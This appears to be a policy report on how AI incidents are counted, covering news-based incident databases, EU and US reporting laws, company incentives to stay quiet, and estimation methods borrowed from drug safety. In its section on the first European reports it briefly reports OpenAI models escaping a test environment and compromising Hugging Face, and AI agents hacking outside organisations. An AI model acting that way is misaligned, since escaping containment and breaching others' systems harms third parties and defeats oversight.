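The four-day window can't explain why the Bitcoin entries weren't merged, because both have the same date. Both also mention investors' fears about cryptography and a price below $50,000, so the merging step should have matched them easily.

In the Taiwanese case, the model misapplied the OECD's definition. It correctly described the harm as "narrowly averted" in its explanation but classified the failed scam as an incident rather than a hazard.

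The Brazilian entry is what Mengesha and colleagues call a composite narrative, a story about a pattern of harm rather than a single event. Such stories can't sensibly be added to a count of individual cases, although this one may matter more than any individual fraud.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of American chatbot users and self-harm shows how much duplicates and composites can affect a count. AIM has no bulk download, so they exported results in batches of up to 100, filtered by country, type of system and type of harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. Most were reports of self-harm, lawsuits that followed, or composite stories about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After they removed the composites and duplicates, three individual cases remained, in which four people came to harm.

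| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The duplicates distorted the trend as well as the level. AIM had eight entries per case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025, so its matching entries rose almost tenfold while the cases in it tripled. The two years would still have been comparable if the number of entries per case had stayed the same, but it rose as the subject became more famous. This is likely to happen with any harm that attracts journalists and lawyers. AIM's total is closer to a count of bursts of news coverage than of incidents.

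AIID had twice as many individual cases as AIM in both years, although it is far smaller. The numbers are so low that the difference could be due to chance.

AIID also includes entries that are not individual incidents, despite having human editors. Of its 12 matching entries for 2025, three were reports of safety tests and three were composites. The team's language model estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two of the composites, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

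Most other harms would produce far fewer than 26 entries per case, because few subjects attract as many lawsuits and feature articles as chatbots and teenage suicide. A wrongful arrest that one local newspaper reports once will probably produce one entry or none.

### Collections that rely on people

AIID had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they happened to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search the foreign press. The editors then try to pick out discrete incidents, which gives cleaner records than AIM's, but the incidents included depend on what a small number of people were looking for.

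Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that AIID added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, but warns against treating the increase as a 36% rise in harm. For example, at least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election had led Atherton to look closely at the local press and then work backwards in time. In the previous three months, Atherton had put much of the work into incidents that AIID had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world.

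Many of the new records also describe old events. Of the first 122 in the May–July batch, only about a third have an incident date in those three months, and one is dated 2020. Researchers can remove the Kosovo project's effect on the timing by sorting records by the date of the incident instead of the date when AIID added them. But the most recent months will then always show too few incidents, because many have yet to be found. The figures for any year take a long time to stabilize, and even then they depend on where the editors chose to search.

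The same practice is also one of AIID's strengths. The international press largely ignored the Kosovan videos, so a monitor that relied on prominent coverage would probably have missed them.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports that AIAAIC holds over 2,000 incidents. That makes AIAAIC somewhat larger than AIID, possibly in part because its broader scope includes controversies.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's reports by risk, harm and severity. The labels make it easy to chart deaths or fraud by year, but the tracker collects no incidents of its own, so any gap or cluster in AIID carries over into the charts. If both show a rise in political deepfakes, the tracker is not independent evidence of that rise.

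| | How stories get in | Who decides what counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Automatic news feed | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| AIID | Submissions and editors' own research | Human editors | 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted; numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Collected from public sources | Its own contributors and editors | Over 2,000 incidents |
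| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Taken from AIID | AIID's editors, with labels from a language model | Depends on AIID |

The numbering in the AI Incident Database (AIID), visible in *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, gives an upper limit on its size. The sizes of the collections can't be added to get a world total, because AIM and AIID probably draw on many of the same news stories.

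### Incidents as a share of the news

The number of reported incidents has gone up in both AIM and AIID. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that reports in the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described a growing volume of incidents in AIM.

AI news overall has grown too, so the OECD also divides AIM's incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. The OECD described this share as stable in its January talk, but the text on AIM's website in late 2026 says it has fallen. The two statements may cover different periods, or both could be describing a slight fall. Either way, incidents have not become a larger share of AI news.

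The share of reported AI events that are incidents can fall while the number of incidents rises, so a lower share does not necessarily mean a lower risk. Suppose the press covers 10,000 AI events in one year, 200 of them incidents, and 20,000 the next year, 300 of them incidents. The share drops from 2% to 1.5%, but reported incidents rise by half. Two ministers could quote these data correctly and still disagree about whether AI incidents are up or down, because one used the count and the other the share.

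Dividing incident reports by all AI news corrects for overall growth in AI coverage. If newspapers hire more technology reporters and cover all AI topics more, incident reports and other AI news should grow together and the share should stay the same. Dividing does not correct for a shift in editors' interest from product launches to scandals, which would raise the share with no change in harm.

The share of AI news that covers incidents is not a harm rate either, because the amount of AI news does not measure exposure to AI. A stock market boom, for example, produces more business stories about AI, which lowers the share of incidents even if AI use has not grown.

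The OECD's February 2026 analysis uses a different kind of share, the proportion of AIM's coverage that goes to each of 14 themes. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

These shares have to add up to 100%, so one theme can decline simply because another has grown. In this invented example, every theme gets more reports in the second year:

| | Reports, first year | Share | Reports, second year | Share |
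|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | 100 | 20% | 400 | 40% |
| Privacy | 100 | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| All other themes | 300 | 60% | 450 | 45% |
| Total | 500 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

Privacy would count as a declining theme here even though reports about it rose by 50%, so a privacy regulator would be wrong to cut staff because of the decline. The OECD is careful to describe its results as patterns of "proportional media coverage". Governments can use these patterns to see which harms the public is reading about, and therefore which questions ministers are likely to face.

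Publishing the number of reports next to each share would prevent this error, but duplicates would remain, and they probably inflate the figures for the most popular themes more than for others.

### Where news monitoring is useful

The main attraction of news monitoring is that newspapers can write about a harmful AI system even if no reporting law applies to it and the company would like to keep it quiet. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws that require companies to report AI incidents are few and narrow, and leave the vast majority of AI use uncovered. News reports also cover deliberate misuse, such as cloning voices to steal money, where a legal duty to report would not help much because criminals would not comply.

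News monitoring is also fast and broad. AIM can add an entry within days of an event. On one day in November 2026, it added entries on scams in Serbia and Turkey, a leak of officials' photographs in South Korea and a British fraudster's forged takeover bid. Matching this would take a large team of editors. Because the sources are public, anyone who doubts an entry can read the articles.

The first objection to counting incidents from news reports is that many harms may never be counted. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, a record has to exist, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of events passed each step, fewer than 12% would pass all six. The real percentages are unknown and differ between harms,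 which is a bigger statistical problem than losing the same share of every type of harm.

Newspapers also choose what to report. The AI Incident Database has published an analysis of AI journalism that mentions political bias, conflicts of interest and what readers want to read. The organisations that run the monitors acknowledge this. In an earlier account of AIM, the OECD called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg".

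A database can hold dozens of entries for three cases and still miss most of the harm, because it counts famous cases repeatedly and omits obscure ones. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for harms that are common and rarely reported, such as small frauds. It is less safe for rare and spectacular harms, where the press may find nearly every case and report it many times. For those, a government should remove the duplicates before it treats the count as a minimum.

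The OECD intends to add other sources to AIM, including court rulings, regulators' decisions and a form that anyone could use to submit an incident. These would bring in cases that no newspaper had covered. The OECD described the form as under development in September 2025 and still did so in December 2026.

In the meantime, a statistics office could make AIM's total much more useful by checking a random sample of the entries. A checker would decide whether each entry describes an actual incident and, if so, how many other entries describe the same one. An entry scores 1 if it is the only one about its incident, and a quarter if it is one of four. An entry that doesn't describe an actual incident, such as a speech about future dangers, scores 0. Multiplying the average score by AIM's total number of entries gives an estimate of how many separate incidents AIM contains.

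At 25 entries a day, AIM gains about 9,000 a year. If a sample of 300 had an average score of 0.4, the year's entries would represent about 3,600 separate incidents, with a margin of error of no more than about 500 either way. This estimate would leave out incidents that never made the news, but it would be comparable from year to year, even if journalists became more interested in AI. Checking 300 entries would take one person perhaps two weeks. The checker would need to search every entry in AIM to find the duplicates, so the OECD would first have to offer a full download, which AIM lacks.

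## Collecting reports from companies, users and regulators

News databases depend on a journalist finding out about an incident. A government can instead collect reports from people with direct knowledge, such as an engineer who saw the failure in a company's logs, a customer who lost money, or a regulator who found the problem during an inspection. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long collected such reports. Legal duties to report AI incidents are too new to have produced usable statistics.

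### Seven design choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries and identify seven choices that a system's designers must make.

| Choice | Options | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning needs candour; accountability needs evidence that can support a penalty |
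| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; to a company, a regulator or another body | More kinds of reporter find more incidents; people trust a body that can't punish them, but a regulator can act |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | One system is simpler; separate systems suit security flaws, which can be dangerous to share |
| How far the risk got | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses are common and teach a lot; accountability mostly concerns actual harm |
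| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Duties suit severe harm; voluntary reports can cover everything else |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity protects people who fear reprisals, but makes it hard to investigate |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing helps others learn; audits and penalties hold companies to account |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. An engineer who could be fined for a mistake has a good reason not to report it, so Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both learning and accountability. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. A statistics office that used both systems would have to match their records, because the same incident could appear in both.

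Different people also know about different incidents. Air traffic staff file only 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database of collisions with wildlife, but they add information to another 7% filed by others. Users will know much of what there is to know about AI incidents, but they rarely contact the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A government that relies on its own web form will therefore miss most complaints. It could instead require AI companies to accept complaints from users, as China does, and to send it the totals in a standard format.

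Counting near misses could help when harms are too rare for their counts to show a trend. One estimate from healthcare puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. At that ratio, a harm that occurs 20 times a year would be accompanied by up to 6,000 near misses. A fall of a fifth would be indistinguishable from chance in the 20 harms but clear in the 6,000 near misses. This works only if people report a steady share of near misses, and if near misses and harms have the same causes.

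### What the law requires

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
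| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | New York State |

A "provider" under the EU AI Act is the company that develops an AI system or model, or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or score people's credit. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines in the table are upper limits, counted from the day the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

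In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems but not Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. The delayed sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

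But Article 73 may not apply to anyone yet. It covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The natural reading is that no provider has to file a report under Article 73 before December 2027, although the amended Act does not say so explicitly. An official count of zero for 2026 would therefore not be evidence that high-risk AI was safe.

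Even after 2027, the reporting duty will cover only some high-risk systems. The Act exempts those that were on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that has sold a hiring tool since 2025 and never redesigned it would not have to report incidents involving that tool. As companies replace old systems, the duty will cover more of the market. If the share of systems in use that are covered rose from 10% to 40%, the number of reports would quadruple even if no system became more dangerous.

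Whoever counts the reports would need to watch for three other features of Article 73:

- Providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. If such a device kills a patient, the death belongs in the separate reporting system for medical devices, and a count of AI Act reports would leave it out.
- A provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, and must report to every member state where the incident occurred. One incident in five countries could thus produce ten filings.
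- National authorities receive reports about incidents in their own country, but some reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These concern systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office then informs the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a chatbot company has its representative in Dublin, an incident in Portugal would go to the Irish authority.

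The Commission is best placed to produce a single total of serious incidents, because national authorities must immediately notify it of each one. However, Article 73 does not require anyone to publish that total.

The guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025 but still seems to be a draft. The European Commission consulted on the draft and a reporting template until 7 November 2025, and said it was seeking alignment with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In late July, another firm, Paul, Weiss, reviewed the Commission's new guidelines and described some on transparency and the classification of high-risk systems, but none on incidents. The delay matters less because the first reports are probably a year away, but providers need to know what to record before then.

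Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

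### The first European reports

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required the report but might not require one for future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the law required even this report.

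Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from tests. One likely reason for the uncertainty is that the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion makes sense for a test that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense when the model breaks into another company's computers.

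A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", but said that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

A count of formal reports would include the Hugging Face incident and leave out RubyGems, even though the AI Office knew about both. A company that reports when in doubt would look worse than one that reads the law narrowly. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing an annual count of the formal reports it received alongside the total number of serious incidents it learned of by any route.

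### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California has required any developer of a frontier model to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The limit is 24 hours for the most urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

The state's emergency office runs an online portal for these reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* says that members of the public can use it too, so an incident may be recorded even if the developer doesn't report it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries describe what could go wrong, so they shouldn't be counted as incidents.

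The portal's page gives no figures for reports received. The public can't get the reports through records requests either, according to CalMatters (2025). The state may share them with the governor and legislators, with trade secrets removed. Starting in 2027, the office must report on the incidents it has been told about, which could provide the first official count under any of these laws.

That count will probably be small, since the law covers few developers and only extreme events. It would be more useful if the office separated developers' reports from the public's and said how many it had confirmed. Otherwise, a campaign that persuaded 500 worried people to use the portal might look like a wave of critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the decisions California has to get right early. It also warns that the state still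 needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened registration for large developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Registration should help with statistics because the state will know which companies could have reported and didn't. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could find out how much a company leaves out by comparing its internal records with the incidents it has reported to governments.

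A company might have to report the same frontier incident in California, New York and Brussels. Adding the three totals would count it three times, and if the reports are confidential, nobody outside government could correct the error. The authorities would need to agree on a shared identifier for each incident. American cybersecurity reporting lacks such agreement. Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and that this makes the data hard to combine.

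### Reports that nobody has to file

Voluntary reports could cover the many AI systems outside these laws, but few places accept them. The OECD's planned public form for AIM has not opened. AIID would accept them, but few of its top contributors come from the companies that run AI systems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026, covering definitions, existing guidance, and how to respond when AI systems malfunction or are attacked or misused. NIST plans to use the results in future guidelines. Those guidelines may lead companies to keep better and more comparable records, but would not by themselves give companies a place to send those records.

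The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its own arrangements in its workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum says it provides channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It advises governments to ensure that sharing information doesn't accidentally trigger a duty to report. The industry has an obvious interest in this advice, but it is sound, because companies would probably tell competitors less about flaws if doing so meant having to file a report. The Forum also warns against deadlines that are too short for a thorough analysis. The EU's two-stage reporting largely addresses this concern, because a company can notify the authorities first and explain the cause later.

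Developers also publish transparency reports about their models. California requires them to publish one before releasing a frontier model, including the model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Because these reports come out before release, they can't be used to count what goes wrong afterwards.

Company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are another possible source. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and face liability if they mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to filings by the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention even the general type of risk, before or after the event.

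The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The difference reflects investors' interests, because a crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, while disinformation may cost the company nothing.

The wording of filings is also a poor guide to what has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents where the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident, and in 378 of these the company left the passage unchanged. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies wrote about more kinds of AI risk. A count of these warnings would mainly measure how cautious the companies' lawyers had become. Many companies also file nothing. Of the 9,001 incidents the team started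 with, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company, and privately held OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Why companies keep quiet

Fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. A report could help a victim win a lawsuit, and it could damage the company's reputation if it leaked. Wei and Heim add that some firms deliberately keep fewer records because they fear a court will see them. Even an honest report from such a firm may contain little useful information.

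Fines may be too small to persuade companies to report incidents. Suppose a company expects that reporting an incident would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine. Silence then has an expected cost of $1.2 million, so a company that cared only about money would not report unless the fine exceeded $20 million. But if confidentiality reduced the cost of reporting to less than $1.2 million, the existing fine would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest why confidentiality and penalties work better together than penalties alone.

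Confidentiality can keep victims and the public from learning what happened. A compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that a victim could still sue using other evidence. The EU offers companies much less protection. Its template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it does not give the company immunity.

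Companies can also use vague rules to avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the disputed defect. Several American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

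Fines and confidentiality won't get a company to report an incident it doesn't know about. A bank may notice that its credit model treats some customers unfairly while the model's developer does not know. In both the EU and California, the reporting deadline runs from when someone becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, so a company that monitors its systems poorly will have to file fewer reports than one that monitors them well. Complaints from users and reports from employees can partly make up for poor monitoring, as can a legal duty to monitor systems after sale, if it is enforced.

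The usual model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received over two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, handed the system over to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the person who reported, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Similar protections might work in other fields. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though they might not do so in practice.

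American railways copied the aviation system, including NASA's role, with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the programme didn't work. So immunity and a trusted recipient are not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI is similar enough to aviation for the model to work there. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, their products cause harm in many industries, and they have almost no labour unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

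Even a successful AI version of ASRS would not measure how often incidents happen. Pilots choose whether to report, so an increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust NASA. The promise of protection probably also attracts more reports of mistakes that the FAA could punish than of problems that were not the pilot's fault. Such a system would be good at revealing how things go wrong with AI, but a government that wanted to measure a trend would do better to count the severe harms that companies must report, and to check company records for any that went unreported.

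## Estimating how many incidents go unrecorded

Statisticians can estimate how many incidents go unrecorded. They can compare a database with records that companies must keep by law, estimate the total from the overlap between two lists, or ask a random sample of people whether AI has harmed them. AI researchers have little experience with any of these methods, but drug-safety researchers have used them for decades, and their results suggest that the unrecorded share can be very large and can change quickly.

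### The example of drug side effects

Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to a national authority, much as anyone can submit an incident to AIID. Researchers can estimate how many side effects go unreported by monitoring a group of patients closely and checking which of their side effects were reported to the authority. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

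That range makes it hard to correct a count for underreporting. A hundred reports would mean about 560 side effects if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do. Half the studies found rates outside this range.

Doctors fail to report many drug reactions, even when they are severe. In the review, the median under-reporting rate for specific serious reactions was 85%. The individual results below come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* and *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020).

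| Severe reaction | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin peels off (Canada, 674 cases) | 4% |
| Anaphylaxis (80 patients) | 47.5% |
| Severe skin reactions (one Australian centre, 81 patients) | 71.6% |
| Bowel obstruction after a rotavirus vaccine (US) | 47% |
| Paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine (US) | 68% |

The Canadian and Australian skin reactions are medically similar, yet the reporting probability was 18 times as high in one study as in the other. The Australian patients were all at one centre, whose staff may have been unusually diligent about reporting. A single correction factor would be badly wrong for at least one of the two studies, and AI incidents vary far more than skin reactions do.

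Reporting can also surge with little or no change in the danger. In 2007, New Zealand's pharmacies began switching to a new version of a thyroid drug, with the same active ingredient but a different colour, size and taste. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. *The Nocebo Effect*, which gives these figures, attributes such surges partly to patients' expectations. France had a similar episode in 2017, when a new version of another thyroid drug received widespread media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 side effects, 42% of all those France collected that year.

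Changes in the law can have a similar effect. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports in the EU's database increased after new legislation in 2012, mainly because patients and other non-professionals sent in more reports of non-serious reactions.

The painkiller rofecoxib had the opposite problem, a real danger that few people reported in time. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found 2,422 reports of heart attacks among rofecoxib users in the World Health Organization's database. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only afterwards. A chart by date of report would show heart attacks rising sharply after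 patients had stopped taking the drug.

By late 2000, European health records contained a strong signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks, four years before the WHO database did. Doctors had recorded the heart attacks as part of ordinary care, whether or not they suspected the drug. Patadia and colleagues caution that their method did not correct for other differences between patients, and that getting access to such records can take up to a year.

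The 94% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Doctors know of official channels for reporting drug reactions, and most AI harms have no such channel, though a strange chatbot reply can attract press coverage that a rash would not. But publicity is likely to cause surges in AI reports too. After a famous lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide, for example, other families may come forward about deaths from years earlier.

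### Comparing with a compulsory record

Self-driving cars offer the closest AI equivalent to the drug studies. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report any collision within ten days, and penalises those that don't. Abraham and colleagues treated these reports as the best available approximation of the truth, and checked how closely AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents followed the reports from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions.

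The team first calculated the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together. Because it ignores the size of the numbers, it would be 1 if AIID always held exactly a tenth of the month's collisions, and around 0 if the number of collisions on California's roads in a month were unrelated to the number of incidents in AIID. The result was 0.123, which, when squared, means that the two series share 1.5% of their variation.

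Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. The correlation was highest when the team compared each month's collisions with AIID's incidents two months later, but even then it was only 0.199, which could be due to chance.

The team also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the same measure that researchers use for agreement between coders, was therefore:

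**κ = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

This is barely better than chance, but the sorting rules made a high score impossible. The rules put any month without an incident in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". That was 54% of months for AIID and none for California, so the two records could not match in those months. In the other 46%, they matched about a third of the time.

The study also contains two inconsistencies. It gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but the dates span only 74. It also reports a minimum of zero collisions a month while stating that every month had at least one. These errors probably don't change the conclusion, but somebody should correct them before a government relies on the exact figures.

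Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in AIID rose slightly over the next six months as the press covered the story, although the rise could have been due to chance. A minister who looked only at AIID would have had no sign that the suspension had nearly eliminated Cruise's collisions.

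The two records differ for good reasons. AIID covers the whole world, and the incidents in the study included some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. California's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover and that few people would want AIID's editors to spend time on.

Small numbers also limit the correlation. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press reported one in 15 of them at random, the correlation between the monthly counts would be only about 0.4. The measured correlation is 0.123, with a margin of error from about −0.1 to 0.3. It therefore looks somewhat worse than random selection would produce, but not nearly as bad as a comparison with a perfect correlation of 1 suggests.

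The study shows that monthly totals from AIID are a poor guide to monthly collisions, but it can't show what share of serious crashes AIID contains because it compares totals rather than individual events. To find that share, a researcher would search AIID for every injury crash in the compulsory record. If AIID contained 12 out of 40, the reporting probability for injury crashes would be 30%. Repeating this every year would show whether press interest was rising or falling.

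Federal data suggest that the AI Incident Database (AIID) records a small share of all crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems for 2024 in the US road safety regulator's data, most of which involved property damage and not injury. AIID never had more than four incidents involving autonomous vehicles in a month, which means at most 48 in a year. There were therefore at least 11 federal reports for each AIID incident, although several reports can describe the same crash.

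Most AI harms have no compulsory record against which to compare other incident counts. The reporting probability for car crashes can't be applied to harms from hiring tools or chatbots, because a crash is easier to notice, leaving a dented car and often a witness. Compulsory records can also have gaps, since companies have reasons not to report incidents.

### Working from the overlap of two lists

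Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300, and 120 incidents appear in both. List B therefore includes 30% of the incidents in list A. If the people who compile list B are equally likely to find an incident whether or not it is in list A, they have found about 30% of all incidents. Since list B has 300 incidents, the estimated total is 1,000.

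In symbols, *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the lists, *m* is the number of incidents in both, and *N* is the total. The assumption is that *m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N*, which rearranges to:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000**

| | In list B | Not in list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In list A | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Not in list A | 180 | **420** | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | **1,000** |

The two figures in bold are estimates, and the rest come from the lists. Together the lists contain 580 different incidents, so an estimated 420 of the 1,000 total are on neither list. The estimated total has a margin of error of about 115 from chance alone.

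The bigger danger is that the lists depend on the same sources. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened, newspapers covered 500 of them, and both lists come entirely from newspapers. List A has 400 of the 500 and list B has 300. If the two teams choose their stories independently, about 240 incidents will be on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 300 ÷ 240, or 500. That is the number of incidents newspapers covered, so even with independent choices the estimate leaves out the other 500.

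The public databases have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AIID and AIAAIC as drawing mainly on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of AIID and AIM likely overlap substantially. An estimate based on any two of these databases would mostly measure how much AI harm the press covers.

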